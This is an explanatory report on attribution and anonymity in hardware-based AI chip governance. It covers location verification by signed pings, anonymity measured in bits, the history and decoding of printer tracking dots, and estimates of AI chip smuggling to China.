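# Attribution and Anonymity in Hardware-Based AI Governance

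## What attribution and anonymity mean for chips, computations and outputs

Hardware-based AI governance uses features in computer hardware to check or enforce rules about artificial intelligence. It focuses mainly on AI chips, which are data-centre processors, such as Nvidia's H100, that companies use to train and run AI models. Governments restrict where exporters may send these chips, and some researchers also want the chips to provide evidence about the computations they run. Both aims depend on attribution, which means linking a chip, a computation or an output to its source. Anonymity is the opposite, meaning that an observer cannot tell which of several possible sources is the true one. A record that helps with attribution usually makes somebody slightly less anonymous. How much less depends on what the record contains and what other information its reader has.

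An inspector may want to know whether an exported chip is still in the country that its licence allows. Moving it to a forbidden place or user is called diversion, the official term for most chip smuggling. The owner, perhaps a cloud company, is willing to prove that the chip has stayed there but would rather disclose nothing else about its buildings, its customers or their models. Companies already face this problem. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia announced that certain "neoclouds" outside the United States, firms that specialise in renting out AI chips, must use its Fleet Intelligence tool to prove where their chips are, as Stanciuc reported in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026). According to the news agency IANS, in *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), the tool verifies the products' identity as well as their location, for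 audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls. Although the inspector is asking only about location, the chip must also be identified, because a reply from an unidentified chip could come from any chip in the right country.

### Where, what and from whom

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists the verification of chip location, compute workloads and AI-generated content among its open problems. Engineers approach each with a different mechanism.

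Location verification checks where a chip is. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a version in which servers in key regions periodically send each chip a short message and the chip returns it. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within five milliseconds cannot be in Beijing. An inspector can therefore confirm that a chip is outside China without learning its address or anything about its computations.

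An attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity, its firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls it) or the programs it is running, which someone can check remotely. Attestations vary widely in how much they disclose. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes a chip that reports only how much computation it has done, a system that distinguishes AI work from other work, and checks on the model or the training data, such as whether a dataset contains material useful for building weapons. For the most intrusive checks, it suggests using a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that is meant to keep its contents inaccessible even to the machine's operator. A regulator could then learn the answer to one question about the data without receiving the data.

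Marks on outputs can show who or what produced them. A watermark is a pattern in a text, image or recording that people do not notice but a detector program can find. Provenance metadata is a signed record that travels with a file and names the tool that made or edited it. A mark may show only that an AI system made the output, or it may identify the model or the user's account, much as tracking dots identified the source of pages from colour printers. The software that runs the model usually adds the mark without involving the chip, so nobody can trace an output to a particular chip unless the operator also logs which chip produced it.

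### Signatures, public keys and certificates

Attestation, provenance metadata, and location checks that tie a reply to one chip all rely on cryptographic signatures. The signing device has two matching numbers, both too long to guess. It keeps one secret, the private key, and gives out the other, the public key. To sign a message, the device feeds the message and the private key into a fixed formula, which produces the signature. Anyone who has the message, the signature and the public key can use a second formula to check whether somebody with the private key signed exactly this message. The check fails if a forger changes even one character, and there is no practical way to work out a valid signature from the public key alone. Signing does not hide the message, which requires encryption, a separate operation.

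An inspector who receives a public key, however, cannot tell from the key alone whether it belongs to an Nvidia processor or to somebody's laptop. The manufacturer therefore issues a certificate, a short document stating that a given public key belongs to a given chip, and signs it with the manufacturer's own private key. If the inspector obtains the manufacturer's public key in advance, that one key is enough to check the certificates of millions of chips. A border officer checking a passport similarly trusts the state that issued it rather than the traveller.

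In a location check, the server sends the chip a fresh random number, so that nobody can replay an old reply. The chip signs the number with its device key, the private key that exists only in that chip. The server checks the signature against the public key in the chip's certificate and notes how long the reply took. O'Gara and colleagues point out that the scheme fails if the owner can read the device key. The owner could then load the key onto a second chip, leave that chip in the permitted country to reply to the server, and ship the original anywhere.

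### Why the key sits in hardware

CNAS reports that neither exporters nor the Commerce Department have a reliable way of knowing who holds AI chips after export. Officials can't rely on asking owners where their chips are, because a smuggler would lie. An inspection may not reveal smuggling either. In one reported case, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia and installed the chips in a local data centre to fool inspectors before sending them on to China.

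A reporting program on the owner's computer is only slightly better. Whoever administers a machine can edit what its programs send out and copy a key stored in an ordinary file. Most earlier work on chip security aimed to protect the user from outsiders, but here, as O'Gara and colleagues observe, the user may be the attacker. If the key is kept in a part of the chip that never passes it to the rest of the system, a dishonest owner has to find a flaw in the design or physically attack the chip to copy it.

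That makes cheating harder but not impossible. Scanning electron microscopes, which can image a chip's circuits, and focused ion beams, which can alter them, are getting cheaper. CNAS adds that designers of commercial security features do not usually plan for a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. Hardware is therefore only relatively secure, and the case for it is strongest against owners who would falsify a form or a log file but would not pay for a laboratory. A rule for high-end data-centre AI chips also need not cover phones or home computers, since these AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, according to O'Gara and colleagues.

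### Device, operator and person

A valid signature identifies a key and, through the certificate, a chip. It does not necessarily identify a person or organisation. Clark and Landau's *Untangling Attribution* (2010) made a similar distinction for the internet, in response to some officials who wanted every packet of data to carry something like a licence plate. The paper separates attribution to a machine, to a person and to a collective body such as a state, and treats these as different problems with different uses. For AI chips, the collective body is normally the operator, meaning the company, university or ministry that runs the hardware. "Chip 4471 signed this reply" is attribution to a device, "Chip 4471 belongs to this cloud company" is attribution to an operator, and "this engineer started the job" is attribution to a person.

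Ordinary business records can link the levels of attribution, from a device to a person. Clark and Landau compare an internet address to a street address, which gives a location but not the name of whoever lives there. But an internet provider has its customers' billing details, and if it also records which customer had which address, it can trace an address to a name. Similarly, a chip's serial number means nothing to a stranger, but the seller's invoice links it to a company, the company's account log links a chip and an hour to a customer, and a payment card or staff login links the customer to a person. These links are made outside the chip and without cryptography. Someone with the business records can therefore identify a person from a signed record that would identify only a device to a reader without them.

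The chain can break when one computer calls on a second, which calls on a third, because the third may not know who started the sequence (Clark and Landau). Similarly, if a chip owner leases capacity to a reseller who leases it to a start-up, the owner's log records only the reseller. The chain can also lead to the wrong person. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013), a guidance document for engineers who design internet standards, gives the example of several people who share an internet address and all lose access to a website when it blocks that address for one person's misconduct. Members of a research group who share a cloud login run the same risk.

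How far along the chain an investigator needs to go depends on the purpose, as Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016) argues for cyberattacks generally. Defenders who want to stop a flood of hostile traffic need only know which machines to block. Armed forces responding to an attack want to know which state or group was behind it. A detective wants an individual, as an FBI agent told Clark and Landau: "you're not looking for a computer; you're looking for a person". Even then, Clark and Landau expect the evidence that convinces a jury to come mainly from searches and money trails. By the same reasoning, the inspector with the export licence needs to identify a device and a country. An official who means to revoke the licence also needs to identify the operator, and only prosecuting a smuggler requires a name.

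Clark and Landau also distinguish private attribution, in which the two ends of a conversation identify themselves to each other, from public attribution, in which an observer in the middle can identify them as well. A chip that sends its certificate to the manufacturer over an encrypted connection keeps attribution private. If it sent the certificate unencrypted, anybody watching the network could read it.

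### Anonymity sets and bits

The standard measure of how much a record reveals about its source is based on the anonymity set, the group of devices or people among whom an observer cannot tell which is the true source. Pfitzmann and Hansen (2010), in *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization*, stress that the set depends on the observer. A chip may be one of thousands of possible sources to a passer-by but the only one to a manufacturer with a sales database.

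Identifying information can be measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates, so singling out one of *N* equally likely candidates takes log₂ *N* bits. That is about 20 bits for a million chips (2²⁰ is 1,048,576) and about 33 for everyone alive (2³³ is roughly 8.6 billion). A fact that is true of a fraction *p* of the candidates supplies −log₂ *p* bits. A primer by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, gives an example using population figures from 2007. A person's birthday supplies 8.51 bits, and residence in one Louisville postcode with 452 inhabitants supplies 23.81. The total, 32.32 bits, is just short of the 32.6 needed to single out one person from the world population at the time. The person's gender adds one more bit, which is probably enough to identify them.

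Suppose a manufacturer has sold a million chips of one model. Of these, 100,000 are in the country the inspector cares about, and 5,000 of those are in one data centre.

| Content of the record | Chips that fit | Bits disclosed | Bits still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model only | 1,000,000 | 0 | 19.9 |
| Model and country | 100,000 | 3.3 | 16.6 |
| Model and data centre | 5,000 | 7.6 | 12.3 |
| Serial number | 1 | 19.9 | 0 |

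The country-level record gives the inspector 3.3 bits of information, which leaves the chip indistinguishable from 100,000 others. The serial number identifies the exact chip. Bits from different facts add up only when the facts are independent. For example, the country adds no information once the inspector knows the data centre.

A record that identifies only a chip's country can still reveal its owner. If a single company owns all 100,000 chips in the country, an observer can't tell which chip was involved but knows which company owns it. Candidates are also seldom equally likely. Pfitzmann and Hansen suggest measuring anonymity by entropy, the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all candidates, where *p* is the probability that the observer gives to each. Ten equally likely operators give 3.3 bits of entropy. If the inspector has reason to put 91% on one of them and 1% on each of the rest, the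 entropy is only about 0.7 bits, less than that of a coin toss, even though there are still ten candidates. Pfitzmann and Hansen warn that entropy can also mislead because it is an average. Adding thousands of unlikely candidates raises it without making the "likely suspects" any more anonymous.

### Unlinkability

An anonymity set describes a single record, but chips that undergo regular checks leave many. Unlinkability means that an observer cannot tell that two records came from the same source. Pfitzmann and Hansen call two messages unlinkable when the observer's probability that they share a sender stays close to one divided by the number of senders. For two location replies from a country with 100,000 chips, that probability is one in 100,000. If both replies carry the same public key, it is practically one, even if the observer does not know whose chip it is.

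Linking records can shrink an anonymity set. Pfitzmann and Hansen assume an observer who forgets nothing, so the set behind a given record can shrink or stay the same size but never grow. Suppose a chip with an unfamiliar key replies from one country in January and from another in March, and shipping papers show that only 300 chips of its model made that move. The observer has narrowed the 100,000 candidates to 300, and a third reply from somewhere else may leave one. If the replies were unlinkable, the observer would have no reason to combine them.

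Cooper and colleagues identify repeated use of the same device identifier or certificate as a cause of this kind of tracking, and recommend fresh or random identifiers instead. That advice is hard to apply to chips. According to Clark and Landau, outsiders should not be able to connect a good pseudonym to its holder, and nobody else should be able to take it over. A permanent device key meets the second requirement well. Inspectors want one for that reason, since an owner who could change the key at will could also swap the chip behind it. But the key protects the owner's anonymity only until somebody matches it to an invoice. Cryptographers have built proofs that a signer belongs to an approved group without revealing which member it is, and these ease the conflict but add some complexity.

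## Printer tracking dots

Colour laser printers have carried permanent identifiers for much longer than AI chips have. Since the 1980s, many models have marked every colour page with faint yellow dots that encode the printer's serial number and often the date and time of printing. Manufacturers introduced the dots so that police could trace counterfeit money, and most customers didn't know about them for about twenty years. An AI chip can prove its identity with a secret key, but the dots use no key, so anybody who knows their layout can read or reproduce them.

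### How the dots encode a serial number

Each dot is about 0.1 millimetres across. The yellow is so pale that people rarely notice it on white paper, but the dots look black under blue light because yellow toner absorbs blue. Researchers at EFF first used a microscope to see the dots and later found that a blue LED torch and a magnifying glass were enough.

According to *Printers and privacy*, a FindLaw legal commentary, a chip inside the printer produces the dots, and the owner apparently cannot remove it without breaking the machine. The printer encodes its serial number and clock reading in a small grid of dots, then repeats the grid across the whole sheet, including the blank parts. On Xerox's DocuColor printers, each grid measures half an inch by one inch. More than 150 fit on a letter-size sheet, so a torn-off piece may be enough to identify the machine.

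EFF deciphered the DocuColor code in 2005. Its *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* describes a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows, in which a dot stands for 1 and an empty position for 0. The top row and the leftmost column are used only for checking. The other 14 columns, with seven positions each, can hold up to 14 seven-bit bytes, about four of which are typically unused. The positions in a column are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 from top to bottom, and the column's value is the sum of the positions that contain a dot.

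As an invented example, suppose printer number 30174682 prints a page at 14:37 on 9 March 2005. The serial number takes up four columns, with two digits in each, and is read leftwards from column 14. The date and time are further to the left.

| Column | Meaning | Positions with a dot | Value | Extra dot in the top row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Minute | 32, 4, 1 | 37 | No |
| 5 | Hour | 8, 4, 2 | 14 | No |
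| 6 | Day | 8, 1 | 9 | Yes |
| 7 | Month | 2, 1 | 3 | Yes |
| 8 | Year, without the century | 4, 1 | 5 | Yes |
| 11 | Serial number, digits 7 and 8 | 64, 16, 2 | 82 | No |
| 12 | Serial number, digits 5 and 6 | 32, 8, 4, 2 | 46 | Yes |
| 13 | Serial number, digits 3 and 4 | 16, 1 | 17 | Yes |
| 14 | Serial number, digits 1 and 2 | 16, 8, 4, 2 | 30 | Yes |

The extra dots are a parity check. The printer adds a dot to the top row of any column that would otherwise have an even number, so every column ends up with an odd number. The dots in column 1 do the same for the rows. If a poor scan misses the dot worth 8 in column 5, the hour reads as 6 instead of 14. But column 5 and the row for the value 8 now both have an even number of dots, so the error must be where they cross, and the reader can restore the missing dot. The check doesn't protect against forgers, who can work out the parity dots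 as easily as the printer can.

EFF researchers printed test sheets at San Francisco copy shops and published the dots from one DocuColor 12 as fifteen numbers, which they could not yet interpret without the printer's serial number. The layout they later worked out decodes those numbers as serial number 21052857 and a printing time of 12:50 on 21 June 2005. Cheung reported in *Electronic Frontier Foundation decodes printer tracking dots* that once supporters had sent in enough printouts, the team needed about a week and less than $1,000 to solve the code. They photographed the dots with a $60 children's microscope.

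An eight-digit serial number has 100 million possible values, or about 26.6 bits, enough to give every printer its own. Without such a mark, examiners have to rely on small flaws that the printing mechanism leaves on paper. Richter, Escher and colleagues (2018), in *Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents*, note that in most cases those methods identify only the printer model.

### From a printer to a buyer

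The dots identify a device, and investigators have to find its owner through business records. In the usual procedure, as EFF described it in 2005, the police read the serial number and manufacturer from the page, and the distributor searches its records of who bought each printer. The purchaser may not be the person who printed the page, especially since DocuColor machines were mostly in offices and copy centres. In a copy shop, though, a printing time accurate to the minute could help the police find the right till receipt or login.

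In the best-known early case, Dutch railway police were looking for the source of forged train tickets. Canton (2008), in *Tracking counterfeits through laser printers*, recounts that two officers visited a distributor, whose records showed only which batch the printer had come in. The officers left with sales information on the whole batch of about 100 printers. The police therefore had an anonymity set of about 100 and needed another 6.6 bits to identify a single machine. If the forgers used only one printer, the police also now held information about the buyers of some 99 unrelated printers.

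The dots can link documents even without sales records. In Fox News' *Secret tracking codes found in laser printers*, Seth Schoen, one of the EFF researchers, gave the example of two documents, one with its author's name on it and the other anonymous. If the codes match, the same printer produced both, whether or not Xerox discloses anything about its customers.

### Development and exposure

Xerox and Canon developed the marking in the mid-1980s, when colour copiers were becoming good enough to worry the authorities responsible for banknotes. *Tracking dots in printers* (2016), a history based on official documents, dates an organised service for the police to about 1993. Each year manufacturers sent their codes to the Japan Business Machine Makers Association (JBMA), which represented an industry that was then almost entirely Japanese. The association compiled the codes into a program called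 BITMAP. Police scanned a suspect banknote and used the program to identify the manufacturer, which then identified the machine.

The public learned about the dots in October 2004, through the Dutch ticket case. A spokesman for the Dutch national police told the online magazine Webwereld that police used the marks successfully, according to *Secret code added to most colour prints* (2004) by EDRi, an association of European digital-rights groups. Dutch members of parliament asked the economics minister to name the manufacturers involved and explain the secrecy. The minister agreed that manufacturers should inform their customers but did not require them to, according to EDRi's *EFF research into hidden codes colour prints* (2005). In November 2004, PC World described the practice in the United States.

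EFF then filed a request under the US Freedom of Information Act with the Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting. Two years later, in the slides *Decoding Identifying Printer Information* (2007), EFF complained that the request was stuck in bureaucracy. It eventually sent requests to ten federal agencies, and in December 2008 the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, which prints US banknotes, released some papers. The *List of Documents Produced to EFF FOIA Request* contains 25 items. About half date from 2004, and many of those concern press interest in a different technology, software that recognises images of banknotes. Only a few concern the dots.

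### Agreements with governments

Those few papers are the best evidence of official involvement. They come from SSG-2, a group of central banks that worked on making banknotes harder to copy. Stone (1998), in *Agenda/Summary for Plenary Meeting*, told members that the group's "Tracing System" had helped police in several countries solve crimes or convict counterfeiters. He added that the JBMA wanted 500,000 yen for a new version of the software, and that copier manufacturers would still identify individual machines for free. The minutes of the group's meeting that June, circulated by the Bank for International Settlements (1998), which hosts meetings of central banks, show that the JBMA had previously paid all the costs. The minutes also include a request that delegates report any difficulty in getting information from a manufacturer.

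The papers show that by 1998 central banks and printer manufacturers were cooperating on a tracing service for the police. Delegates from 21 countries attended the June meeting, and *Tracking dots in printers* counts 23 countries that received the software. Stone's summary mentions a signed memorandum of understanding with the JBMA, but that agreement covers a different measure, detectors that make a colour copier recognise a banknote, which does not require identifying anybody. Manufacturers undertook to install these detectors in all new production lines from January 1997. For the dots, *Tracking dots in printers* quotes only the phrase "voluntary arrangement".

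How voluntary the arrangement was can only be inferred. Canton writes that countries were reluctant to allow sales of colour laser printers that nobody could trace, while EFF's 2007 slides mention the threat of import restrictions only as a question. Xerox's German documentation for one DocuColor model states that the marking system meets a demand by "numerous governments". *Printer watermark obfuscation* (2014), whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *Analysis of Printer Watermarking Techniques*, found no law requiring manufacturers to track users in this way. The two statements are compatible, since a government can press a company without passing a law.

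Accounts of the Secret Service's role also vary in certainty. Out-Law News' *Commissioner says printers could break human rights law* reports that the agency admitted to a deal with manufacturers. EFF's slides state more cautiously that private negotiations "may" have happened, possibly as early as the 1980s. EFF later concluded from the released papers that all major manufacturers had probably made a secret agreement with governments. That reading is reasonable, but nobody has published such an agreement.

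Peter Crean, a senior research fellow at Xerox, told EFF that the company handled each Secret Service request individually and identified machines only for suspected counterfeit currency, never for pamphlets or letters. EFF pointed out that no law enforced this company policy or gave outsiders a way to check it. Dutch police were already using the marks in cases involving railway tickets. *Tracking dots in printers* reports that Europol, the EU's police agency, had built up a central BITMAP service, and that by 2007 it was handling more requests about other documents than about forged euros. Use had therefore widened beyond currency, but some of those documents may well have been forgeries too, so this doesn't show that anybody abused the system.

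### The European Commission's reply

In November 2007 Satu Hassi, a Finnish Green member of the European Parliament, asked the European Commission whether the codes and what manufacturers disclosed to customers were consistent with EU law on data protection and consumer protection. The justice commissioner, Franco Frattini, replied in January 2008.

Frattini (2008), in *Answer given by Mr Frattini on behalf of the Commission*, wrote that the Commission knew of no specific law on the tracking mechanisms in EU countries or at the European level. He said that information from the codes was not necessarily personal data, but that where it could identify individuals, its use might violate the rights to privacy and to protection of personal data. He added that the existing Data Protection Directive applied whatever the technology.

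The condition attached to the possible violation matters more than the violation, which press coverage focused on. Like a chip's serial number, the code identifies a person only to someone who can match it to sales records, and only if the buyer was an individual and not a company. Frattini's answer left open how likely such a match had to be before the law applied, and it proposed no action. EFF responded by asking which governments, including authoritarian ones, knew how to decode the dots.

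### The Dresden study

In 2018 researchers at the Technical University of Dresden published the broadest technical survey of the dots. It covered 1,286 prints from 141 individual printers by 18 manufacturers, according to TU Dresden's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018). Some of the prints came from an earlier collection by the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, which had studied the dots in 2005. The number of printers is sometimes given as 106, but that is the number of models.

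The researchers found four encoding schemes, in grids with 48, 64, 69 or 98 points. The DocuColor grid also has 98 data positions (14 × 7). Moody's *Researchers Reveal Details Of Printer Tracking Dots* reports that they could extract the manufacturer and serial number in all cases, and the date and time for some printers. Eighteen brands may share so few schemes because, as EDRi explained in 2004, a handful of companies make the printing mechanisms used in many brands' machines.

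The paper's abstract mentions one new pattern, which agrees with Moody's account. The Register's *German researchers defeat printers' doc-tracking dots* (2018) described all four patterns as previously undiscovered, but the abstract is the better authority. The researchers did not choose their sample at random, so it can't show what share of the world's printers leave dots. By 2017 EFF had stopped updating its list of models and advised readers to assume that all recent colour laser printers leave some tracking code, perhaps one that does not use yellow dots.

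The Dresden team also released a free program, DEDA, that reads the known patterns and can obscure them. It fills empty positions in the grid with more yellow dots so that no one can recover the original code. Timo Richter, who developed it for his thesis, said that people should be free to uncover wrongdoing in companies and government bodies. The program covers the four schemes the team knew about, and users cannot be sure that their printer adds no other marks.

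The university also asked the manufacturers about the dots. Most declined to comment. One referred the researchers to Germany's central bank and the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, an international body, but neither could provide any insight.

### The Reality Winner case

The dots are best known from a case in which their role remains uncertain. On 5 June 2017 The Intercept, a US news site, published a top-secret National Security Agency (NSA) report that it had received as a leaked paper copy. The published pages still had yellow dots. Errata Security, a security firm, decoded them and showed when and on which device the document had been printed, according to Sophos News (2018).

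The dots in the published version, however, cannot have led the FBI to Reality Winner, an NSA contractor. The Department of Justice announced her arrest about an hour after the report appeared, according to Quartz's *Computer printers have been quietly embedding tracking codes in documents for decades*. The FBI's affidavit in support of her arrest does not mention the dots and relies instead on ordinary office records. An internal audit narrowed the search to the people who had printed the report, and email records connected Winner with The Intercept.

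Investigators may nevertheless have used the dots. An agency that has the leaked pages and can read the code can quickly compare the serial number and time with its print records, so somebody probably did. Sophos News suggests only that the dots "may have been one of many clues". Winner accepted a plea deal in 2018, so no trial tested how the FBI had identified her. TU Dresden's publicity for the Dresden study went further than this evidence allows. Its English press release says that the dots "reportedly" led to her identification, while the German one, *Geheime Daten auf dem Druckpapier* (2018), presents this as fact.

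The dots probably mattered less in this case than they would have elsewhere, because an intelligence agency keeps detailed logs of who prints what. A copy shop or household usually keeps no such logs, so the dots may be the only lead. The Intercept published the pages with the dots intact, which let anyone who knew the code read a printing time and serial number previously available only to people with access to the paper.

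### Dating forged Pokémon cards

In 2025, sceptical collectors of Pokémon trading cards used the dots to check cards that dealers had been selling as prototypes. The game's designers had supposedly used these cards for testing in 1995 and 1996, and Certified Guaranty Company, which grades collectible cards, had certified them as genuine. Many of the cards had dots that encoded a 2024 printing date. The company acknowledged the problem and asked owners to return the cards for investigation.

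The collectors wanted to know only when the cards were printed, not who printed them, so they didn't need the manufacturer, a court order or a sales database. The dates come from the printer's clock, which someone may have set wrongly, so a date on a single page is weak evidence. But it is hard to believe that a clock was nearly thirty years fast by accident, and several cards contradicted the same story.

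### Design properties that shaped the outcome

The initial secrecy had the longest-lasting consequences. It kept counterfeiters from learning about the dots, but it also kept customers, legislators and data-protection officials from examining the system for about twenty years. Hassi's question reached the Commission long after police in some twenty countries had begun using the software. The secrecy also offered little technical protection. A small group with a cheap microscope worked out the DocuColor code, and Xerox could not then remove the marks from pages already in circulation.

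Owners could not turn the dots off, and most did not know about them. A reasonable argument for not allowing an opt-out is that counterfeiters would be the first to use it. But without one, manufacturers marked every user's pages to catch a few counterfeiters. The banknote detectors avoided marking everyone's pages but, unlike the dots, they give police no lead when a counterfeiter evades them.

The serial number also stays the same for the life of the machine, so pages printed years apart can be linked, and one page with a name on it is enough to compromise the anonymity of the rest. Resale can cause misattribution, because after a private sale the distributor's records still lead to the original owner, who may know nothing about what the printer has produced since.

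No rule specified who could decode the marks or for what purpose. In the 1990s, practical obstacles partly limited decoding, because a police force needed the BITMAP software and the manufacturer's help. Anyone who learned the code independently could avoid these obstacles, and EFF knew of no law against using it privately. Collectors benefited from this in 2025, but an employer or a hostile government could just as easily use the code to look for the source of a leaflet.

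Finally, people can add to the marks or alter them. The Dresden program does this to hide a printer's identity, and a skilled forger could in principle print another machine's number and incriminate its owner. A cryptographic signature would stop a forger from making up a valid code but not from copying a complete signed pattern from a genuine page, because paper, unlike a chip, cannot sign a fresh random number at each check.

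## How a chip's location is verified

A location check depends on the chip's ability to sign a fresh number. Regulators want such checks to detect diversion. Most of the concern is about China, to which the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips since October 2022.

### Estimates of diverted chips

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have diverted, because only the schemes that prosecutors or reporters uncover become public. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that 466,000 smuggled chips reached China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% range of 211,000 to about 1.1 million. Together they have the computing power of about 660,000 H100s, roughly a third of China's total. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), an interview for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET),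 cites a similar figure, over 450,000, which is enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling in two ways. On the export side, it added up the chips in indictments and news reports, about 157,000, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, but treated anything from 10% to 80% as plausible. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips that each might sell. The two methods gave 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, but each estimate has a range of about tenfold, so their agreement is only modest support. The second also relies heavily on an earlier CNAS estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024, which had a range of 20,000 to 800,000.

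The cases that researchers can trace in public records are much smaller. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report by the investigative nonprofit C4ADS, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Chinese universities and research institutes also bought at least 56 restricted chips in six months, as part of larger contracts. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

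### What a licence cannot show

An export licence permits a seller to send particular goods to a particular buyer, but it creates no record of where the goods are a year later. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that export filings give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cumulative totals of what buyers have received, not current inventories. Jacob Feldgoise, a CSET researcher, told Tavenner that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that each sale creates an opportunity for smuggling. Foreign factories make most of the chips, so the chips may never pass through the United States, where police could intercept them.

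Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to Kondi. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, recounts that a newly formed Singapore entity took over Megaspeed three weeks after the United States blocked sales to companies with headquarters in China. Suppliers could ship to Megaspeed without a licence because it was Singaporean on paper. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to Epoch AI. The gap of about 50,000 doesn't prove that the missing processors went to China.

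In November 2026 the US government issued rules that require a licence for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Officials can now examine a buyer in those countries before the chips leave, but they need another way to know where the chips are afterwards.

### How a delay becomes a distance

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggested checking the location of exported chips with pings, which are short messages used to measure how long a reply takes. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number, times the signed reply and verifies the signature. It then converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance and checks whether the chip's declared location is within it. The server's own clock measures the delay, so the owner can't falsify the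 result by changing the time on the chip.

The conversion needs only the speed of light. In optical fibre, light travels at about 200,000 kilometres per second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Let *T* be the measured time, *d* the distance to the chip and *v* the speed of the signal. The signal covers the distance twice, so the journey alone takes at least 2*d*/*v*. Signing, routers and detours all add time, which means that *T* is at least 2*d*/*v*, and therefore

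*d* ≤ *vT*/2.

For a round trip of 1 millisecond (ms), the limit is 200,000 × 0.001 / 2 = 100 km.

Suppose an owner declares that a chip is in Singapore but installs it in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away. If a landmark server in Singapore pings the chip, the reply takes at least 2 × 3,800 / 200,000 seconds, or 38 ms, even through a perfectly straight fibre. A chip in Singapore would probably reply within a few milliseconds.

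| Reply to a server in Singapore | Maximum distance | Places that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | Singapore and nearby parts of Malaysia and Indonesia |
| 3 ms | 300 km | Also Kuala Lumpur |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | As far as Hainan, China's southern island province |
| 38 ms | 3,800 km | As far as Shanghai |

If the inspector only wants to know that the chip is outside China, a reply well below 20 ms is enough. Someone might use a radio or laser link, which is faster than fibre, so a stricter check assumes the vacuum speed of light, 300,000 km per second. This lowers the limit for Hainan to about 13 ms, which a chip that is really in Singapore can still meet easily. The stricter limit is harder to meet where landmarks are further away. IAPS estimated that perhaps more than half of properly located chips would fail the check, because their replies take indirect routes.

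### Why a slow reply proves little

Real networks are often much slower than light. In IAPS's example, a signal takes 4.665 ms to travel one way from Tokyo to Osaka, so the chip could be up to 933 km away. The cities are only about 400 km apart, but this limit still excludes China. From Shanghai to Osaka, the one-way time is 24.24 ms, so the chip could be up to 4,848 km away. That range includes both Japan and China, so the inspector learns only that the chip might be in China and that somebody should investigate.

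A slow network route can make a chip fail the check even when it is at its declared location. According to IAPS, the average network round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 ms, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul as Shanghai is. Landmarks close to the declared location reduce these false alarms.

An owner can delay replies, but this raises the limit on the chip's distance and makes the chip look farther away. In the Singapore example, a delayed reply from Shanghai would only be more suspicious. The owner would need a faster reply, and no equipment can make a signal cover 3,800 km in 2 ms. Dark fibre, a private optical line without other customers' traffic, can remove detours and congestion but not the travel time at the speed of light.

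Cheating is easier near borders. Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdańsk in Poland are about 100 km apart, so a fast private line could bring a reply from one to the other in about a millisecond. IAPS estimates that such a line would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month. It would also help a cheater whose verifier had based the time limit for replies on ordinary internet speeds.

When a verifier estimates a chip's exact position from several landmarks, deliberate delays towards some of them can also shift the estimate. IAPS cites experiments by Gill and colleagues in which such attacks moved the apparent position by up to 1,000 km and had a 74% chance of escaping detection. According to other work that IAPS cites, an intruder who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift the estimate by about 700 km. Checking only whether a chip is outside a forbidden area is safer, provided that the landmarks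 are trustworthy, because a dishonest owner can't pass that check by adding delay.

The owner can always stop a chip from replying by switching it off or blocking its connection. A registry of exported chips would show which ones have stopped replying, but some of those will be broken, in storage or in a data centre with no outside connection.

### Stolen keys and hardware fingerprints

The timing shows only how close the signing device is. An owner who has copied the device key to a decoy in Singapore would pass every check, and more landmarks would not help, because the decoy is actually there.

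Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, note that Nvidia's confidential-computing system, which holds these keys, was not designed to resist advanced attackers with physical access. They propose identifying a chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead. Parts of the chip race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip. The manufacturer would record each chip's results for many random starting values before sale, and a server would later have the chip repeat the race with one of those values.

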